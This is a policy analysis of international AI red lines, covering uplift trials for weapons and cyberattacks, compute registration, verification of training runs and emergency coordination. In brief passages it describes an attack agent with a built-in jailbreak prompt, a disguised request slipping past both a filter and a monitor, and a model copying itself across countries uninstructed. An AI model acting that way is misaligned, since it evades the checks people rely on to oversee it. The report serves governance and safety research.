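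Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before failing, but none of the differences in task success was statistically significant for the full groups. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced success slightly or more than doubled it.

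Bad advice explains part of this weak result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reanalysed one task in which participants made choices on a computer before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them finished the task. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan. The success rate at the laboratory stage may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent (12 out of 29), almost twice the 21 per cent from the original count.

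According to Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis, models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial probably understates how much current models could help a novice. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak also warn against relying on a lack of laboratory experience to stop an attacker.

Novices gained much more on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often scored even higher on their own, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

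Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their effort, but a fourfold difference is hard to explain that way. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The London signatories described the evidence fairly when they reported "substantial" uplift in writing protocols and some help in the laboratory, though they could have added that the laboratory trial found no significant difference in completion.

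### A number for "substantially"

Researchers at Amazon have proposed a definition that negotiators could adapt. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people with limited scientific training to write attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Experts then scored the plans without knowing whether a model had helped.

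Some participants used an unreleased AI model from the start. Others wrote a plan with only the internet, and some of these then revised it with the model. Gupta and colleagues called the uplift "material" if the model improved at least one score in both comparisons, and if each improvement was statistically significant and equal to at least 10 per cent of the scoring scale.

Only the radiological plans met this definition. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its content filters, and when it repeated the test, the model no longer crossed the threshold. A government could use the same sequence of testing, fixing and retesting before release.

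The definition needs work before it goes into an agreement. If a model raised the estimated chance of a successful attack from 1 per cent to 9 per cent, the attack would be nine times as likely, but the increase would fall short of the 10-point threshold. Negotiators could add a second limit for relative increases. They would also need an independent tester, because Amazon chose the threshold and applied it to its own model. The expert scores are also only predictions, because nobody can safely try the plans.

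### How many people does a trial need?

Suppose 10 per cent of novices complete a task with the internet alone and 20 per cent complete it with an AI model. A standard approximation gives the number of people *n* needed in each group to detect this difference:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8] ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent. Using 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which is called its power. The trial would therefore need about 200 people in each group, and would still miss one in five models that doubled the success rate.

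Hong and colleagues chose groups of about 75 people because they expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to succeed, but far fewer did. The trial is weak evidence that the models were safe, because at the success rate observed in the internet group, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Rare successes are even harder to study. To detect a rise in the success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group. Real attacks may succeed this rarely, so researchers have to study easier tasks and estimate what the results mean for a complete attack.

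A trial with 400 people on Hong and colleagues' schedule of 39 four-hour sessions would take 62,400 hours of participants' time. It would also be slow. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, and two newer leading models came out during the sessions. Regulators could run such a trial on every new model only if they were willing to delay each release by months.

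Testers could run automated tests on every model and save full trials for models that cross an early-warning threshold. They could also compare several models with the same internet group. With 200 people per group, testing three models together would take 800 people instead of the 1,200 needed for separate trials. The models would have to be available at about the same time, because the internet group's tools also improve.

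Researchers who study how AI helps with weapons may also unintentionally break national security laws or weapons conventions, according to the International AI Safety Report, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Governments could remove this legal obstacle before a crisis by authorising particular laboratories to do the research and agreeing on what they may publish.

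In 2025 several companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A treaty could likewise require safeguards unless the developer can rule out such help, so a small trial that found nothing would not be enough to clear a model.

### Can anyone enforce these lines on open-weight models?

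A serious objection to both red lines concerns open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards by training it further. Strict rules for closed models would achieve little, because attackers would use open ones. The London signatories describe current safeguards, especially for open-weight models, as "fragile and routinely bypassed". The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) describes a freely available attack agent with a built-in prompt for getting past a model's safety limits.

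One answer is to test models before release, when the developer still has the only copy. This could work, but every country with capable developers would need to take part, because attackers anywhere could use a model released in just one country.

Another answer is to filter documents about the most dangerous biology out of the training data, so that the model has no such knowledge for a user to unlock. Users can still supply the missing documents or train the model on them, so the signatories expect filtering only to slow the spread of these capabilities. They don't propose it for cyberattacks, probably because attackers need many of the same skills as ordinary programmers.

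Developers have been slow to adopt even this partial measure. The US company Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026, seven months after the London meeting. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company filtered duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the training data. The company promises to filter for individual kinds of harm in future training.

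Reflection also judges Beam by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of comparable open-weight models. This is reasonable for one release, because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is already available. But if novices' success rate starts at 10 per cent and each new model raises it by two percentage points, it reaches 20 per cent after five releases, although no single model made a substantial difference. A red line on uplift therefore needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a named year.

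Governments can also use safeguards that don't depend on controlling the model. An attacker with an unrestricted model still needs physical materials to make a biological weapon, so DNA screening remains useful after the model is released. Cyberattackers need only a computer and a vulnerable target, so defenders have to fix weaknesses faster than attackers find them. The objection is therefore strongest for the red line on cyberattacks, though even there, delaying a model's release gives defenders more time.

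### The one-year forecast on cyberattacks

In April 2026 the London signatories predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. By early December, several governments had reported AI-driven attacks.

Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed its first five cases of attacks by AI agents in late November. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, but none caused major disruption. Italy's incident response team reported that agents had broken into a large number of systems within a few hours. Its British counterpart reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which interrupted online services.

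Google has also warned that AI gives attackers with few resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). The signatories were right that attacks would become faster and cheaper, and that some damage would follow.

It is harder to show that weak attackers now have state-level capabilities. Nobody knows who carried out the Swiss attacks, so a skilled group or a government may have been responsible. The Hacker News adds that the British cases involved old weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Exploiting these at high speed is dangerous, but it doesn't require the rare skills that people usually associate with state hackers.

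Britain's cyber chief expects AI attacks on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). The Swiss cases show that such attacks have already begun elsewhere, though the 2028 date may look late compared with the London forecast.

People may disagree about whether the forecast has come true by its April 2027 deadline because the signatories did not define "certain state-level" capabilities. They could have named an observable event, such as a criminal group without state support using AI to shut down a regional power grid for a day. The same description could also have served as a tripwire, an agreed observation that sets off an agreed response.

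### How ready are the lines on misuse?

| Question | Beijing lines on weapons and cyberattacks | What the London statement adds |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is banned or required? | Substantial help with designing weapons, work that two conventions forbid, and autonomous attacks that cause serious losses | A list of precautions, with DNA screening the most concrete |
| At what threshold? | No figures for "substantially" or "serious" | A call for governments and developers to set cyber thresholds jointly |
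| By what measurement, and with what error? | A call for testing methods | A call for national testing capacity; existing uplift trials are mostly too small to rule out important effects |
| Who checks, and with what access? | Regulators and an international audit, with no terms of access | Authorities with early access to models that may give high biological uplift |
| What follows a breach? | Loss of access to global markets for countries with weak rules | Delayed release above a cyber threshold, but no penalty for ignoring it |
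| Is there a text that officials could table? | A public statement that refers to two existing treaties | A public statement that calls for a "legal compact" without drafting one |

The Venice statement partly fills the fourth row. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asks developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. Each government would therefore judge its own companies, and its rival would have to trust the result.

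Officials could begin with DNA screening while scientists work on the uplift thresholds. Experts would need to draft a short annex with the sequences to flag, the minimum order length, the rate of missed orders inspectors will tolerate and a procedure for updating the list. Companies that already screen orders could test the draft on past orders before any government signed it.

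## Could governments register large models and verify each other's claims?

Unlike DNA screening, most measures in the IDAIS statements would require governments to know which powerful AI models exist, who is training them and whether developers describe them truthfully. The signatories propose registration to inform governments of which models exist, and verification so that governments can check what they are told.

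### What the signatories asked for in Beijing and Venice

In March 2024 the Beijing signatories wanted each government to register models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds", according to the IDAIS text. They also wanted registration to give governments "levers" to stop companies from distributing or running dangerous models. They proposed that a country's developers have access to global markets only if an international audit found that the country's rules met common standards.

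These auditors would examine a country's regulations, so a government could pass the audit with strict laws that it rarely enforced. The penalty would also have little effect between the United States and China, because the main American companies already don't offer their chatbots in China.

Six months later, in Venice, the signatories addressed how developers must show that their models are safe. Under the Safety Assurance Framework that IDAIS published, models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above the threshold would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Outside auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records.

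The signatories set a high standard for safety cases, which must offer a "quantitative analysis" that would convince the scientific community. Suppose a developer argues that its model will not help anyone make a virus. A filter misses 1 dangerous request in 100, and a monitoring team misses 1 in 20 of the requests that get past the filter. Together they let through 1 in 2,000. But if a disguise that fools the filter always fools the monitoring team too, they let through 1 in 100. Ordinary test questions can't show which figure is right, because attackers will search for a disguise that fools both.

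Developers cannot yet meet this standard. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, concludes that established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks. All four IDAIS conveners were on its steering committee. A government that applied the Venice standard literally would probably have to block every model above the early-warning threshold.

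Neither statement gives a figure for its thresholds. The choice between compute and capability also affects when a government finds out about a model. A developer can calculate training compute before a run begins, but can test capabilities only after at least some of the training is done. Compute thresholds therefore suit registration, and capability thresholds suit the decision on release. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 study of AI rules, likewise treats compute thresholds as a first screen for models that may need closer attention.

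### Existing rules in Europe, California and China

The European Union and California have already set thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. China's 2023 measures on generative AI have no compute threshold and require filing for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people.

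| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it | Publish a report when releasing a model; report serious incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | Pass a security assessment and file details of the algorithm |
| What the authorities receive | Evidence that the model meets the threshold, and technical documents on request | Incident reports, and large developers' summaries of risks from internal use | The assessment and the filing |
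| What the public can see | A list of models with systemic risk, without trade secrets | Safety frameworks and release reports; incident reports are exempt from public records law | The name of the model or service, the company, its region and the filing date |

The European rule is closest to the Beijing proposal because its duty to notify can begin before training ends, but it applies only to models that companies offer in the EU. A Chinese laboratory could train the country's largest model and use it internally without filing anything under the 2023 measures. California's law does not require a company to announce the start of a training run.

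The closest the United States has come to a federal register was a reporting requirement in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares that order with the EU's AI Act and Britain's voluntary scheme. All three rely on figures from developers, and none has an independent technical way to check them.

### How many chips does a large training run need?

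Inspectors can look for chips more easily than for arithmetic. Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of the H100, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40 per cent of that speed. In 100 days, each chip performs:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.46 × 10²¹ operations

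The run therefore needs about 29,000 chips:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.46 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimated that 10,000 such chips use about 10 megawatts of power. They also compared eight proposals for international agreements and how to verify them. Four of the proposals would ban training above a set limit, and the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest.

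| Training compute | Where the figure appears | Chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | The strictest proposed ban | 290 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | The EU's AI Act and another proposed ban | 2,900 | 3 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's law | 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Two proposed bans | 290,000 | 290 megawatts |

A developer can also use fewer chips for longer. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 7,900 chips and 8 megawatts if it is spread over a full year. A rule that covered only large clusters could miss such a run, so governments would also have to count the total computing in each run.

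### What share of a country's chips must inspectors account for?

Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which China has 1.12 million. If all of China's chips matched the H100, the 100-day run would occupy 2.6 per cent of them. To rule out a hidden run of that size, inspectors would have to account for more than 97.4 per cent of the country's chips, or more than 99.7 per cent for a run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

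An estimate of China's chip stock that was wrong by 5 per cent could miss 56,000 chips, almost enough for two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. The United States has many more chips, so a hidden run of that size would use an even smaller share of its stock.

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those million chips would be enough for more than 30 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only if one owner, or several working together, could gather them.

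### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain at about threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slowest of these rates and in about seven months at the fastest.

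A threshold that stays at 10²⁶ FLOP would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. If governments lower it to keep up, they have to look for smaller data centres. With a threefold gain, the 29,000-chip run would need only 9,600 chips within a year.

But developers of leading models also keep using more computing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Ansari cites estimates that the amount doubles every six months, and a proposal to raise the EU's threshold tenfold. Officials should raise the threshold if they want a short list of the most advanced models, but lower it if they want to track a particular dangerous capability. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to see "the most advanced AI" and to stop dangerous models, and a single compute threshold is unlikely to serve both purposes for long.

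Restricting computing power could slow this erosion somewhat, because researchers also need chips to test new algorithms, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out.

A developer can also stay below a threshold without inventing a better algorithm, by using distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and 10²⁴ to distill it into a small one. The small model gains some of the large one's abilities, but its own training run falls below the thresholds in Europe and California. If the large model belongs to a company in another country, the government where the small model is developed may not know about either model.

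Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because it can look like ordinary use of the model to anyone watching the data centre from outside. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the computing goes into the attempts. California's law counts the computing used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards its threshold, but an inspector would still have to separate it from the computing used to serve customers.

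Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that none creates a duty for this kind of computing. A register would therefore also need to cover models that reach a capability threshold, regardless of how much compute their training used.

### Finding and inspecting data centres

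Governments can combine several methods to check what developers and rival states declare. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for technical maturity, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assessed six main approaches. Together with later designs, their work gives this picture:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
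| Chip counts and inspections | Who owns the chips and where large clusters are | Small or hidden sites; what the chips are doing | Usable now at declared sites |
| Records of computing work | Whether a declared run happened as described | Runs on undeclared chips | Still in research |
| Devices on cables and power lines | Traffic or power use that declared work does not explain | Activity at other sites | Mostly designs |
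| Mechanisms on chips | How much each chip computed, and perhaps for what | Older chips and skilled tampering | Years from wide use |
| Audits, interviews and whistleblowers | False records, secret sites and motives | Anything that insiders keep quiet | Usable now, with unknown success rates |

The supply chain is the easiest place to count new chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at these companies could record each chip before anyone could hide it.

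Chips already in use are harder to find. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. With 1,000, it can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and with 100 it fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images for data centres and found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but none below that.

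The 29,000-chip run should therefore be detectable from space, but the same run spread over a year might not be. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller sites. But a determined government could hide a larger one, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities with up to 100,000 chips.

A trusted server can also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers could cover the world for less than a million dollars over several years.

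Inspectors who visit a data centre can compare serial numbers with a register and look for damage or unrecorded equipment, but they can't tell from the outside whether a machine is training a chatbot or forecasting the weather. A crude alternative is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they are off, which works without new technology. Barnett expects that states may refuse access to military data centres, and counting chips elsewhere, however carefully, would not account for the ones inside them.

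### Checking records of computing work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to check what chips in declared data centres have been doing. At random moments, each chip's built-in software would copy the part of the AI model in its memory and calculate a hash of it, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data and that nobody can use to recover the data.

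The developer would also keep a full record of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read their hashes and ask the developer to match each hash to a record. Then they would rerun parts of the training to check whether the recorded steps produce that model. To pass with an invented record, a developer would have to find false steps that produce the same result, which Shavit thinks would be very hard.

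This requires surprisingly few inspections. Suppose all of China's 1.12 million chips save a copy about once every ten days, and 29,000 of them are taking part in a forbidden run. Over 30 days, each of those chips has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one copy. If inspectors check 93 chips at random, their chance of finding evidence is about 90 per cent:

1 − (1 − 0.026 × 0.95)⁹³ ≈ 0.90

Copies count as evidence only after a run has passed the limit, so Shavit's method reliably catches runs of about twice the permitted size. The method also depends on a complete list of chips. Inspectors need to sample only 93 chips if every chip is listed, but they would never sample a hidden data centre with 29,000 unlisted chips.

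Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could monitor the world for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, if there were 10 million chips three times as fast as the H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had about 280 inspectors in 2021. Catching runs a hundred times smaller would take about a hundred times as many inspections, so a low threshold would require a much larger agency.

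Researchers have since worked on checks that need less computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which a computer records training in blocks and a customer later recalculates some of them inside protected hardware. The check allows for small rounding differences, because two chips may not produce the same numbers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a declared model produced a particular answer. The checker follows a random path back through the model's network and tests whether the numbers at each step are consistent. Both methods check only declared work, so inspectors would still have to search for undeclared chips.

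Cloud companies already keep simpler records for billing, including which chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari cites software that identified AI training from such data with 95 per cent accuracy. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs and the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time for both kinds of job, it flags 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Inspectors would have to look into nearly 600 jobs, and they don't yet know how well the software works when a customer tries to fool it.

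### Building the checks into chips

A meter on each chip could count its operations directly. H100s already contain counters, but Nvidia added them to help engineers find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software. A more secure design gives each chip an allowance that runs down as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new coded licence.

Ansari found that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are also the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to reach data centres, for a total of five and a half to eight years. A government that ordered the work after an AI shock would have to rely on other methods in the meantime.

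Both governments would also have to trust the chips. Officials in each country might suspect that the other country's companies had built a hidden way to spy into their chips. Baker and colleagues consider external devices a better option for chips already in use, because some could be added without replacing the chips. Power meters could show that a data centre used more electricity than its declared work required, and devices on network cables could compare the traffic with what the operator reported.

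Baker and colleagues expect that governments could evade all of these technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. According to Ansari, no published study gives even the false alarm rate when inspectors use power consumption to detect AI training.

### Audits, interviews and whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can report violations that no instrument would find. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but their success would depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

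Suppose each person who knows about a secret training run has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. If 100 people know and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If only ten know, it falls to 18 per cent. AI could reduce the chance of a report, because a laboratory that automates most of its research needs fewer people. A government can also protect whistleblowers in private companies far more easily than in its own secret programmes or its rival's.

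Interviews could reveal inconsistencies between employees' accounts, and national intelligence agencies could look for secret projects without the other side's permission. But evidence from spies is hard to share, and the accused government will probably call it a fabrication.

Auditors can check whether a developer ran the tests it reported and installed the safeguards in its safety case, but they can't make a poor test informative. The *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, describes the science of evaluations as still in its early stages, with AI capabilities advancing faster than evaluators can test them. An audit could therefore confirm that a developer followed every agreed procedure even though its model was dangerous.

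### Can inspectors check a model without learning its secrets?

The most serious political objection to verification is that inspectors might be spies. A leading model's weights are extremely valuable, and the same chips may also run military software. A rival could learn how far ahead a laboratory is from just the size and timing of a training run.

Hashes answer part of this objection, because inspectors can store them without seeing the data behind them. But checking a hash still requires a computer to process the original data. Shavit proposes doing this without giving inspectors direct access to the data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes special hardware in ordinary data centres, and a separate data centre that both governments have verified to run the confidential checks. The governments would still have to agree on that centre's building, computers and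 guards.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that does not need a processor both sides trust. The device would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and hash everything that passed through. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of every signal sent to the inspectors, so the operator could confirm that the inspectors received only hashes.

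The device also has to stop the operator from sneaking out the results of secret work. The operator could hide them in parts of ordinary network traffic, such as numbers that software normally picks at random, much as someone could hide a message in the second letter of each word of an innocent text. The device would replace those numbers with ones chosen by a digital coin flip that both sides contribute to and neither can control.

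Inspectors would later ask for the data behind a random selection of hashes. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 requests would give them a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). They could have the data checked in a secure facility and learn only whether it complied with the rules.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, a small expense if it keeps a treaty from failing for lack of evidence. But the design covers only the cables, so inspectors would also have to watch the building in case someone carried data out on a disk. The operator would have to store the original data for as long as the agreement required. Exact reruns are also difficult, and if inspectors tolerate small differences, the operator may be able to hide information in them.

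*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper published the same month, suggests letting each government use its own trusted computers for the reruns and then cross-checking the results under controlled conditions. This would remove one source of suspicion, though each side's computers would still have to process data from the data centre under inspection.

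These methods are a good answer to the claim that verification must expose a company's secrets, but they work less well for military sites, where a government may not want to admit that a data centre exists. An agreement could exclude such sites, but then each side would have to accept the risk that the other would train a forbidden model there.

### The research agenda from Singapore

The signatories in Venice proposed international funds for research on safety and verification. They wanted the funds to reach "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, but gave no figure or list of contributors. Scientists at the two Singapore meetings continued with the research questions.

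*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "certain verification mechanisms" among the areas where rivals could benefit from cooperation, and compares this with Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. The priorities in the more detailed 2026 update include chips that can prove what they have been running without exposing trade secrets, and test facilities where evaluators never see a model's weights and developers never see the tests. Another priority is a way for authorities to learn how companies use powerful models internally before release, which would fill a gap in China's filing system.

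The Singapore documents don't set thresholds or assign anyone to build these tools. The contributors to the 2026 update include an employee of Huawei, which makes AI chips in China, but nobody from Nvidia. Nvidia's absence is a practical weakness because mechanisms on chips would need both companies.

Baker and colleagues give engineers a more useful list of things to work on, including network devices, sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and small trusted clusters. They recommend running pilot programmes and having outside experts try to defeat each design. The online summary of *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That timeline is short enough to justify starting now, although the work would not be ready for a crisis next month.

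### What officials could put on the table

| Question | What the Beijing and Venice statements contain | What laws and research could add |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is banned or required? | Registration of large models and training runs; safety cases for advanced models | The EU's notification duty as a model for registration |
| At what threshold? | No figures | 10²⁵ FLOP in Europe and 10²⁶ in California, with regular reviews and a separate capability test |
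| By what measurement, and with what error? | A call for research on verification | Chip counts and sampling calculations; few error rates from real data centres |
| Who checks, and with what access? | National authorities, independent auditors with access to staff, systems and records, and an international audit of national rules | Inspectors on the scale of the IAEA, with confidential checks of hashed records |
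| What follows a breach? | Loss of market access for countries with weak rules | Fines under European and Californian law; nothing agreed between rival governments |
| Is there a text that officials could table? | Two public statements | Existing laws and draft treaties from outside the dialogues |

Other fields already have the kind of institution needed for the fourth row. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish disarmament research centre. The organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention does so with about 100 international staff. An AI inspectorate could be a similar size if it concentrated on the largest training runs.

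Registration is much closer to ready than verification. Within days, officials could use the European and Californian wording to draft a domestic duty to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and each government could tell the other how many runs it had registered. To check those numbers, they would need inspections with measured error rates. Each country could start by offering one commercial data centre for a trial in which the operator hid some training runs and the other country's inspectors tried to find them.

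## What plans exist for coordinating in an AI emergency?

In the first hours of an AI emergency, governments would mainly need to tell each other what had happened, whereas a reliable inspection system would take them years to build. The signatories in Venice proposed agreements for such emergencies in September 2024. Since then, other experts have worked on lines of communication between Washington and Beijing.

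### The emergency agreements proposed in Venice

The signatories want each government to set up an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. These authorities would then write a global contingency plan together, and an international body would ensure that every country adopted a minimum set of measures. In the text IDAIS published, the signatories ask states to prepare "regardless of their development timescale", so disagreement about when dangerous AI will arrive would be no reason to wait.

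| Part of the agreements | What the signatories ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| National authorities | Power to detect and respond to incidents at home | Which powers, such as whether an authority can order a shutdown |
| International body | A forum for the authorities, which could later set standards | Members, voting rules and any role during an emergency |
| Incident reporting | A system designed by experts and authorities, with central databases | What counts as an incident, who reports it and how soon |
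| Tripwires | Adoption by every state | Every observation and every response |
| Contingency plans | A global plan for "severe" incidents | What makes an incident severe, and who does what |

The signatories define none of these five parts. The early-warning threshold, which is triggered by tests before release, comes closest. It would not help officials decide what to do about an AI agent already spreading through hospital networks.

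A usable tripwire needs an observable event and a response. For example, governments might agree that if a model copies itself to computers in two countries without being instructed to, those countries' authorities will speak within 12 hours and ask cloud companies to preserve their records. Officials could disagree about the 12-hour deadline, but they would have a specific proposal to discuss.

They would also need to know how often a tripwire goes off by mistake. Suppose developers release 20 leading models a year and run five tests on each. If 1 per cent of the tests give a false alarm, officials will hold about one unnecessary emergency meeting a year, which is tolerable. At 10 per cent they will hold about ten, and probably stop taking the alarms seriously.

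### Keeping AI agents away from nuclear command

Two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have made narrower proposals for military emergencies. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published them in September 2026 as separate American and Chinese perspectives in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*.

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes proposals from two experts who both worry that a government could mistake an accident for an attack. If an AI system malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fell under a hacker's control, the country it damaged would struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the damage.

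Sisson wants to allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, and proposes a military hotline for AI incidents.

Sisson and Jiang agree that no AI system should attack nuclear command on its own initiative, but they differ on attacks that a person orders. Sisson's rule would allow these. *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, a policy paper from May (Jiang, 2026), also suggests that neither country attack the AI systems inside the other's nuclear command at all. In an earlier paper from the dialogue, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson), former senior Pentagon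 official Colin Kahl suggested a pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command.

These sound like the same promise, but they would permit different attacks:

| Attack on the other side's nuclear command | Sisson's rule (September 2026) | Kahl's pledge | Jiang's pledge (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent starts it without orders | Forbidden | Probably forbidden, though a government could deny that it "used" the agent | Forbidden if it hits an AI system |
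| A general orders it, and AI carries it out | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if it hits an AI system |
| Human hackers without AI corrupt the data that an AI system relies on | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden |

Sisson's rule is probably the easiest for military planners to accept, because it puts no target off limits. That also makes it the least reassuring, since a government that finds an intruder in its nuclear network will take little comfort in learning that a human sent it.

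The word "initiate" also needs a definition. If an officer approves a cyber campaign on Monday and an AI agent chooses the targets for the next two weeks, a human has arguably initiated every attack. Jiang anticipates this kind of problem and wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the phrase to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

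A harder problem is that neither side knows exactly which networks belong to the other's nuclear command. Jiang acknowledges that these systems are spread out and may include civilian equipment, and he asks the two countries to explore how to distinguish them from other systems. A list of protected networks would solve this, but it would also show an enemy where to strike. The countries could instead protect whole categories, such as all military communications satellites, though they would then have to give up many other targets.

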